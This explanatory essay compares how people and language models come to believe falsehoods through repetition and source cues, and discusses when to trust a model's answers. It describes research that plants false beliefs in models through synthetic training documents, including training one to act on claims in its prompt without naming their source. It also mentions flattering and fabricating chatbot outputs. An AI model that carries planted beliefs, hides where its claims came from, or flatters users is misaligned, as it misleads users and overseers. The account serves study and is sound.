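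Contrary to a common assumption, *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) found that repeating false statements, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", made people rate them as truer even when they knew enough to reject them. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, argue that this happens however absurd the statement is, but that the change is harder to see when hardly anyone believes it. Suppose repetition multiplies the odds that someone accepts a statement by 1.35. Acceptance of a doubtful statement then rises from 50% to 57%, and acceptance of an absurd one from 2% to 2.7%. Repetition can therefore affect everyone even if few people end up believing the absurd statement.

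Repetition makes statements seem truer to young children too. Vanderbilt University's *Study shows that repeated statements are more often judged to be true* (2020) describes an experiment in which Lisa Fazio and Carrie Sherry found this effect regardless of age or prior knowledge. The youngest participants were five, and children that age can already keep track of who has been right.

These experiments measure ratings, and someone can rate a statement as a little truer without relying on it. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) provides stronger evidence. People answered general-knowledge questions, and two weeks later read stories containing errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb". On a later test, they gave some of these errors as answers to questions they had got right the first time, even some they had answered with the highest confidence. People who have seen a claim repeatedly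 also tend to think they knew it all along, according to The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories*.

### Predicting a popular falsehood

For a model in pretraining, frequency matters more directly. Suppose a share $q$ of the passages about goldfish memory say that it lasts three seconds, which is a myth, and the rest say that it lasts months. If a model gives the myth probability $p$, its average loss on the words that settle the matter is

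$$L = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p = q$. If 80% of the passages repeat the myth, the average loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the model gives the myth a probability of 80%. A model that gave the truth a probability of 99% would have an average loss of 3.69, and training would push it back towards the myth.

In 2021 Stephanie Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The best model they tested gave truthful answers to 58%, compared with 94% for people, and larger models were generally less truthful. Those models had little or none of the post-training that developers now use, so the result is better evidence about pretraining than about current chatbots.

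True answers may still have an advantage when errors are inconsistent. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with the right solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would split its probability evenly between the right solution and all the wrong ones combined. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right solution 59% of the probability. When the wrong solutions all followed a single false rule, the figure was 49%, which shows no preference for the truth. Smaller models showed no such preference in either case.

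The 59% is much less impressive than the 87% that the same model scores on a more common measure. That measure compares the right solution with one wrong solution at a time, so a model that spreads its probability over a dozen possible errors passes easily. The result for consistent errors also had an exception, as the model slightly favoured the right solution when a false rule corrupted only one step of the working. Still, popular myths are more like a false rule than random errors, since nearly everyone who is wrong about goldfish says three seconds.

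### Learning which text is reliable

A model can improve on a single average by using clues about where a passage comes from. Suppose encyclopedia entries are right about goldfish 95% of the time, forum posts are right 55% of the time, and the training text has equal numbers of each. A model that can't tell them apart does best by giving the true answer a probability of 75%, for an average loss of 0.56. Telling them apart can reduce the loss to 0.44, so training favours recognising kinds of text. But the model learns what encyclopedias and forums tend to contain, not that encyclopedias are right. Whether it answers a question about goldfish like an encyclopedia or like a forum depends on the prompt and on post-training.

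Developers can make the clues more obvious. In 2025 Tianyu Gao and colleagues put each web page's address at the start of its text during pretraining. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well on standard tests as one trained in the usual way on 50% more text.

Models can also learn to absorb more from a source that has been reliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave code names to many of a set of 4,000 famous people, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Each definition of a code name began with one of two meaningless tags. In the first stage of fine-tuning, definitions with one tag always agreed with questions and answers about the same code names ("What did xyz do? Queen"), and definitions with the other tag never did. In the second stage, the model saw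 new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions, so nothing in that stage showed which definitions to believe. The model was still better later at answering questions about people whose definitions had the reliable tag.

This is a little like the four-year-olds' preference for a speaker who had been right before. But the effect was small, and on a more direct test the model learned even better from definitions with a tag it had never seen. Ordinary text also rarely marks good and bad sources so clearly.

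### Baking cakes at 450 degrees

Researchers can test how readily a model accepts a falsehood by inventing one and training the model on it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 false claims, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is about 350°F). For each claim, the researchers had another model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, as if the claim were true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with ordinary web pages.

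The model also applied the claim in other tasks. It used 450°F when writing code for a smart oven, and the claim affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. It usually maintained its false claims through four rounds of argument with another model, whereas a model that had only read a claim in its prompt often abandoned it. More reasoning didn't help much. A Qwen model with the same training mentioned that 350°F was common advice, considered both temperatures, and chose 450°F.

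Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less firmly implanted. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. The strictest classifier detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented news dated after the model's training cut-off.

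Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to see whether the apparent source mattered. Attributing the claims to respected real institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made no difference. Whether the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another mattered much more. This may not conflict with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result, because in their experiment the tag helped to predict other text, whereas in Slocum and colleagues' experiment every source said the same thing, so distinguishing the sources would not have improved the model's predictions.

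Even disclaimers saying that a claim was false weakened the model's belief only in the most blatant falsehoods. This may be because a disclaimer gives the model one sentence that denies the claim, while training on next-token prediction still rewards it for predicting all the sentences that take the claim for granted.

Warnings can fail with people too. In 2005 Ian Skurnik and colleagues repeatedly told older adults that certain health claims were false. The repetition helped them remember this soon afterwards, but three days later it made them more likely to remember the claims as true. They apparently still found the claims familiar but had forgotten the warning. Most later experiments have not found that corrections backfire like this, so for people a clear warning is usually better than none.

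Learning one falsehood may also make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones in general. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether each of 24 real things and 24 invented ones was real. A model's score was the average probability it gave to "real" for the real things minus the average for the invented ones, so a perfect score is 1. Training a small Qwen model on documents about a single false claim lowered its score from 0.94 to 0.62.

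In their main experiment, they tried to produce a model that would accept any claim placed in a special part of its prompt. They counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. The original model succeeded 9% of the time, largely because it nearly always named the source of the claims it accepted. To make it accept claims without naming the source, they trained it on documents about 10,000 other false claims. It then succeeded 86% of the time on simple questions about claims it had never seen.

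### Conflicting sources in the prompt

A model that can name a source may not weigh it sensibly. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event, and attributed each table to a made-up source. Since both versions were equally plausible and the models couldn't have read about either, any consistent preference had to come from the source. Eleven of the 13 favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media users.

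Repetition reversed this. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and the government's once, all the models shifted towards the social media version, by 30 percentage points on average. Showing the same table from two different users produced only a slightly larger shift, of 34 points. When the researchers instead listed both users above a single table, the shift was only 6 points. The models responded far more to repeated text than to the number of users who agreed.

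Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect, and cite a 1992 experiment in which repetition influenced people's judgments more than information about a source's credibility did. The results are similar, but the models had a much easier task, because they were shown that both tables had the same author, whereas people in such experiments usually have to rely on memory. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but didn't fully restore their original preferences. However, the models had to answer immediately, and might have detected the duplicate if the researchers had let them reason first.

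Other tests also find that models use sources inconsistently. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model always followed the trustworthy source when two disagreed, and Llama models tended to follow whichever came first. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models wrong suggestions and told them how often the source was right. Gemma followed 1.3% of these suggestions when told the source was right 20% of the time, and 58.6% when told it was right 90% of the time, while GPT-5.4's responses changed little. Gemma's response may be reasonable, since it makes sense to listen to a source that is usually right.

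### "Do I believe that?"

Judging sources also requires keeping what someone believes separate from what is true. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues introduced a test of this in *Belief in the Machine* (2024) and published results for 24 models in 2025. In one task, a user states a belief and then asks about it: "I believe that goldfish forget everything after three seconds. Do I believe that?" The answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true. GPT-4o got 98.2% of these questions right when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Models did much better when the false belief belonged to a third person, such as "James".

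Newer open models still make this mistake. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave the task to ten models, including several from the Qwen 3.5 family released in 2026. With "I believe", the models were on average 28 percentage points less accurate on false beliefs than on true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and reversed with "I seriously doubt".

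The models seem to make this mistake because they judge whether the belief is true instead of saying whether the user holds it. When a model fact-checked the belief in its written reasoning, it got 25% of the false-belief questions right, compared with 76% when it didn't. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false beliefs from 48% to 81% for "believe" and similar verbs. The models could evidently tell what the user believed, but they tended to correct the user instead of answering. Correcting people is often helpful, but a model taking notes for a doctor should record that a patient thinks antibiotics cure colds.

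Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading closed models, some of which seem able to follow other people's mistaken beliefs well. On the false-belief tasks in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points higher than people, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about the same as people. But those tasks didn't involve users' own beliefs, so models that do well on them could still make the mistake that Suzgun and colleagues found.

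### Finding out later that a source was bad

In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss had students read articles on subjects such as whether anyone could build a nuclear submarine. Some students read that the submarine article was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately afterwards, a net 23% of readers had changed their opinions to agree with articles from trusted sources, compared with 7% for the same articles from distrusted sources. Four weeks later, the figures were 12% and 14%. The students remembered some of the content but no longer used the source to judge it.

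Two years later, Herbert Kelman and Hovland had participants listen to a talk and, three weeks afterward, reminded some of them who had given it. Among those who were reminded, trusted speakers were again more persuasive than distrusted ones. Later researchers haven't always found that distrusted sources gain influence with time, but the effect of the reminder shows that people can sometimes go back to a claim they have absorbed and judge it again by its source.

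Slocum and colleagues tried something similar on their fine-tuned models. They told each model that its recent training had included something false, and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. Belief in the implanted claims fell only slightly. In some cases, models trained on the documents alone could name the claim when asked what falsehood they had recently learned. But they named it about as often when asked for a recently learned *truth*, so they were identifying a subject that stood out without distinguishing whether the claim was true or false.

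Developers might be able to train models to keep a better record of where their information came from. In 2024 Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues attached an identifier to each document in a collection of invented biographies, and trained a small model to give the right identifier along with its answer. Nobody has shown that this works for all of a large commercial model's training data, and a fact that appears in thousands of documents has no single source to name. A more practical approach is to supply documents in the prompt, as with web search, which gives the model information about who made a claim and lets developers remove sources that turn out to be bad.

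People and models both tend to adopt the claims they encounter most often, which works fairly well until many sources repeat the same mistake. Someone who discovers that an uncle invented his war stories can stop believing the ones they remember hearing from him, though they may still believe a few whose origin they have forgotten. A model that learned the same stories in training would be in the position of a person who had forgotten where all of them came from.

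## When to trust a model's answer

People misremember conversations, repeat myths and give wrong reasons for their own choices, yet everyone has to rely on what other people say. Some defenders of language models conclude from this that a model's errors are no special reason to distrust it.

The premise is true, but the conclusion follows only if trust depends solely on how often a source is wrong. A pharmacist who is wrong one time in fifty is worth asking if she says "let me look that up" when she is unsure, if the doctor would probably catch what she misses, and if she could lose her licence for carelessness. A stranger on a bus might be wrong just as often but have none of these safeguards.

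### Who makes more mistakes?

The defenders have a good case on error rate alone. In *FlowBench* (2026), people and models answered questions about where things were after a movement in a pictured scene. On real images, GPT-6 Astra got 94% of questions about relative position right, compared with 87% for people. On questions that required judging a distance, it got 86% and people got 71%. People often answered as if nothing had moved. However, they beat the standard models on simulated scenes. The margins are also rough, because people and models answered different selections of questions.

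Experts make mistakes too. They wrote the questions and answers for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a hard test for AI systems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 of its physics questions found 16 whose official answer was wrong or physically impossible.

But an average doesn't show which answers to doubt. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan on how we guess what someone knows. If a friend is fussy about grammar, for example, we expect her to be good at constructing sentences too. The researchers found that such guesses work fairly well for people but much worse for language models. Someone who has just watched a model solve a hard equation may trust it to count the mugs in a photograph, and it may get the count wrong.

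### Sounding sure

A person who doesn't know an answer often hesitates, and listeners notice. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot's wording gives readers similar clues. Across several experiments, 301 people read answers and explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, but didn't show it to the readers.

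The models' own probabilities were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75 to 78% of the time. When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates were higher for the right answer only 59 to 60% of the time, not far above chance. On multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. Readers therefore missed most of the useful information about doubt in the models' probabilities.

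Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Length is a reasonable clue to whether a person knows a subject, because someone who doesn't will find it hard to write a hundred sensible words about it, but a model produces them as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

Readers did take notice when an explanation began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's probability, and in those cases readers were better at judging whether the model's answers were right. But their own answers didn't improve, because they could tell that the model's answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it. When readers overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A warning is therefore most useful to someone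 who can look elsewhere. Readers also have to take it into account, and *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that a model's confidence did little to predict whether users switched to its answer.

These models are old, and some of their successors admit ignorance much more often. People's reactions to a confident answer have probably changed less. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the right answer is five. Participants could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions made it answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

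According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, people working alone got about 46% right. With a chatbot available, they got 71% right when its advice was right and 31% when it was wrong. In the first experiment, those who opened the chat followed over 90% of its right answers and about 80% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

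If $p$ is the share of puzzles the chatbot gets right, these figures imply that it improves people's scores when

$$71p + 31(1-p) > 46 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 0.375$$

So deferring to the chatbot wasn't foolish on average, even when half its answers were wrong. But we should worry that people distinguished so little between its good and bad advice, on puzzles they could often have checked with simple arithmetic.

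### Asking a second source

People usually check an unreliable source by asking another. If three sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three are wrong in $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of cases. If the second and third are copies of the first, all three are wrong in 10% of cases, a hundred times as often. Someone who sees only three matching answers can't tell whether the sources are independent or copies.

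Most real sources fall somewhere in between. If two sources have the same error rate $e$ and their mistakes have a correlation of $r$, then

$$P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}) = e + r(1-e)$$

If two sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second is wrong in 55% of the cases where the first is, so checking against the second catches fewer than half of the first one's mistakes.

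Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. The comparison with random picking makes this agreement look more unusual than it is, though, because tempting wrong options attract people too.

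Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a more dramatic contrast that doesn't hold up as well. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an event would happen by a certain date. Spiro took each forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. He gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters picked numbers between 0 and 1 at random, without consulting each other, and half the questions came out yes. Their errors would still have a correlation of

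$$\frac{\text{variance of outcomes}}{\text{variance of outcomes} + \text{variance of forecasts}} = \frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/12} = 0.75$$

So we can't tell much from 0.77 about whether the models share mistakes, and the human figure comes from other research. The more useful result is that the combined forecast of the site's human users was considerably more accurate than any of the three models.

Voting is a direct test of whether agreement helps. If fifteen independent sources were each right 80% of the time, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had fifteen models vote on legal questions, and the majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong mostly chose the same wrong option. Someone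 without the answer key wouldn't have known which model was best, so voting may still have been sensible.

Asking one model repeatedly is an even weaker check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed graduate-level science questions that students had put to GPT-4.1 fifty times each. On 77% of the questions, at least four fifths of its answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. A smaller model that reasoned before answering was wrong 28% of the time when its answers agreed that often. The problem arises because every attempt starts from the same weights, which is also true of models newer than GPT-4.1.

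There is evidence on the other side too. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models from different families picked correct solutions more often than a vote among one model's own attempts, by up to 20 percentage points on a mathematics contest. The panel's wrong answers were scattered enough for the right one to win. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) found that programs written by different people tended to fail on the same test cases even more than programs written by different models. Human-written and model-written programs often failed on different cases, so combining one of each worked well.

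People also copy one another. Two newspapers that print the same agency report are one source, and so are two colleagues who asked the same chatbot. The value of a second opinion depends on where it came from. Asking a second model is better than asking the first one again, and consulting a document or a person with separate access to the facts is usually better than either.

### Right once or right every time

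*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants, and 18 models tried them repeatedly. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when the researchers counted only consistent success across repeated tries and variants.

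Small error rates produce a gap like this when they compound over many questions. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent of one another, the probability that it gets four questions in a row right is $0.97^4$, or 89%. For a hundred in a row, the probability is 5%. A long task in which every step depends on the one before can therefore fail even when the error rate is low enough to hardly matter for a single question.

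The exam exaggerates how often current models fail at easy questions in general, because it was built only from starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. But it does show that many of the failures were lapses, since the five best models, given several chances, solved at least one question in every group.

Asking a model the same question several times reveals mistakes it makes only some of the time, but not those it makes every time. *EarthRecord* (2026) put 226 questions about changes in land, based on satellite images, to models three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions and wrong all three times on 20. Its results were mixed on the other 13, the only ones where repetition gave any sign of trouble. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, had mixed results on 100.

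People are also inconsistent, sometimes more so than models. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found that, on one set of questions about values, people gave the same answer to differently worded versions about 85% of the time, while the models did so 90 to 100% of the time. But someone who miscounts mugs because she is tired can usually say that she is tired.

### Who answers for a mistake?

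In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited nonexistent cases generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received the answer that it was. The following year, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had received wrong information about bereavement fares from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

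A model has no licence to lose and can't pay a fine, so courts look for a person or company to hold responsible. This gives a user some protection when an airline or a hospital is responsible for the answer, but very little when someone asks a general chatbot about a rash and never tells anyone what it said. A doctor who might face a lawsuit can also take more care over a particular patient, whereas a developer can only make the model more careful in general.

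People and chatbots each have advantages when it comes to correcting mistakes. A colleague who learns that she gave you the wrong date can tell you, and will probably remember next time. A user's correction doesn't change a chatbot's weights, and the chatbot doesn't contact the people it has misled. But a developer can fix a fault for everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made ChatGPT flatter its users, whereas no medical school could retrain every doctor that quickly. However, the same central control had allowed the fault to reach millions of people.

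The fact that people make mistakes too is a poor reason to trust a model as much as a person with the same score, because several of the things that make human errors tolerable are weaker in models or work differently. It is a good answer, though, to anyone who demands that models never err.

### Seven fault lines

Some researchers think the comparison is mistaken from the start. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people form judgments and models only continue text, however similar the results look. They list seven differences:

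| Fault line | People, on their account | Models, on their account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from the senses and from company | Start from text |
| Parsing | Take in a situation | Cut a string into tokens |
| Experience | Draw on remembered events and intuitive physics | Draw on which words go together |
| Motivation | Have goals and feelings | Have none of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes | Rely on surface correlations |
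| Metacognition | Notice doubt and can withhold judgment | Must always produce an answer |
| Value | Have something at stake | Have nothing at stake |

*Epistemia* is a term for what happens when plausible wording replaces evaluation, so that a user feels she knows something without having judged it.

Several rows of the table are sound, such as those saying that models have no remembered childhood and lose nothing when they make a mistake. Others are too strong. For example, a model can output "I don't know" just as it can any other answer, and some current models do so often. The row on grounding also sometimes compares people and models that have different information. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that a model reading a transcript may miss a threat that a person would hear in the speaker's voice, but a person reading the transcript wouldn't hear the voice either.

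Their most important claim is that models work from statistical regularities in text and not from representations of the world. They support it by describing text generation as a walk through a graph in which each step leads to a likely next token. This description is accurate but does little to support the claim. Someone typing an email also produces one word after another, with some words more likely than others. The description doesn't explain how the model computes the probabilities, and any representation of the world would be part of that computation.

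In two experiments, researchers changed a model's output by altering its internal activity. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could still read from its internal activity which discs were on which squares. When they altered the activity to flip a disc, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity representing Texas as an intermediate step before the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

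These are representations because they correspond to something outside the text and the model uses them to get its answer. But they can be badly flawed. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi routes in New York. It gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%. The evidence therefore indicates that models can form representations of the world, but that good answers don't guarantee good representations.

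Epistemia doesn't depend on that dispute, because Quattrociocchi and colleagues say it persists even when a model is accurate. That makes it a claim about users, and the puzzle experiments suggest that many users do stop evaluating. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) calls the idea "a sound warning built on the wrong comparison". People also accept finished answers from one another all the time, and hardly anyone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia has examined the evidence. Hila (2024) puts the worry more precisely in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, arguing that models can reliably pass on what others have established but can't supply the understanding of why it is true. If experts come to rely on models in their own fields, fewer people will have that understanding. This gives a doctor a reason to keep learning medicine, but much less reason to distrust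 a model's answer about train times.

### A library that writes

Alison Gopnik, Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in 2025 that we should think of large models as *cultural technologies* rather than minds. Like writing, print and libraries, the models let people use what other people have found out. On this view, asking whether a model is an honest informant is as odd as asking whether a library is honest. Readers learned to trust print because publishers, reviewers, librarians and libel laws developed around it, and models will need something similar.

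Gopnik's earlier work with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy shows what she thinks such a technology lacks. They asked children, adults and models how to draw a circle without a compass, given a choice of a ruler, a teapot with a round base and a stove. Most people associate the ruler with a compass, but only the teapot helps. Children aged three to seven usually chose the useful object in problems like this, somewhat more often than the best model did.

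Comparing a model to a library explains well why its factual knowledge is only as good as what people wrote. The comparison explains less well how a model can produce things that nobody wrote. A model can state something false that no person ever claimed, as ChatGPT did when it said Gary Marcus had a pet chicken. It can also produce a proof that no library contains.

### Checking instead of trusting

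Both arguments start from how a model acquired its knowledge, but that alone doesn't settle how reliable the model is. On Goldman's account of justification, a process should be judged by how often it yields true beliefs, which we can find out by measuring. Where nobody has measured this, how the model learned is still useful evidence. For instance, if a model learned from text, we have reason to expect trouble with facts that few people wrote down.

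When someone can check the answer itself, its origin hardly matters. In Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones, whether a professor or a model wrote the proof. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress in 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, and a reported Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. People still have to confirm that the statement being proved means what they think it does, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

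Without such a check, even a model with a good average leaves its user a lot of work. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that in June 2026 the best model got six or seven out of ten research-level problems right. A mathematician with those ten proofs would have had to find the three or four that were wrong.

Whether a check is worth the trouble depends on four things. If $e$ is the chance that an answer is wrong, $d$ the share of wrong answers the check would catch, $H$ the harm from acting on a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of checking, then checking pays when

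$$e \times d \times H > c$$

Suppose a model is wrong about train times 5% of the time, missing a train means a two-hour delay, and the railway's website catches nearly every mistake. Checking the website takes one minute and saves about six on average. Asking the same model "are you sure?" is quicker but may catch almost none of its mistakes.

### Four kinds of request

Common knowledge is the safest thing to ask a model to recall. Thousands of passages give the boiling point of water or the plot of *Hamlet*, and a mistake is unlikely to do much harm. The exceptions are popular myths and facts that have changed recently.

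Models are least reliable when they recall rare facts from memory, such as a minor poet's birthday, a page number or a little-known court ruling. Asking several times will expose some guesses. It is better to have the model search and then to open the page it cites, since a model can also get citations wrong.

Summaries of a text that the user supplies are much safer to trust, because the model works from the text itself and the reader can check the summary against it. The remaining errors tend to be subtle. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined nearly 4,900 summaries of scientific work by ten models. These were almost five times as likely as human-written summaries to generalise too broadly, for example by turning "the treatment was effective in this study" into "the treatment is effective". Asking the models for accuracy didn't help and often made the problem worse. Newer models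 may be more careful, but a reader who plans to act on a summary should check the relevant sentence in the original text.

Checkable work deserves the most confidence, provided someone checks it. People can run tests on a program, substitute a solution back into its equation, or show a translation to someone who speaks both languages. Tests catch only the faults they look for, so passing three easy ones is little reason to trust a program. People also need to keep their ability to check. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed participants over three rounds of questions. Their use of AI on difficult problems rose from 50% to 74%, while their confidence that they could verify the answers fell from 86% to 68%. That fall may partly reflect realism about harder work, but someone who can no longer tell whether a program is right has to judge it by how good it sounds.
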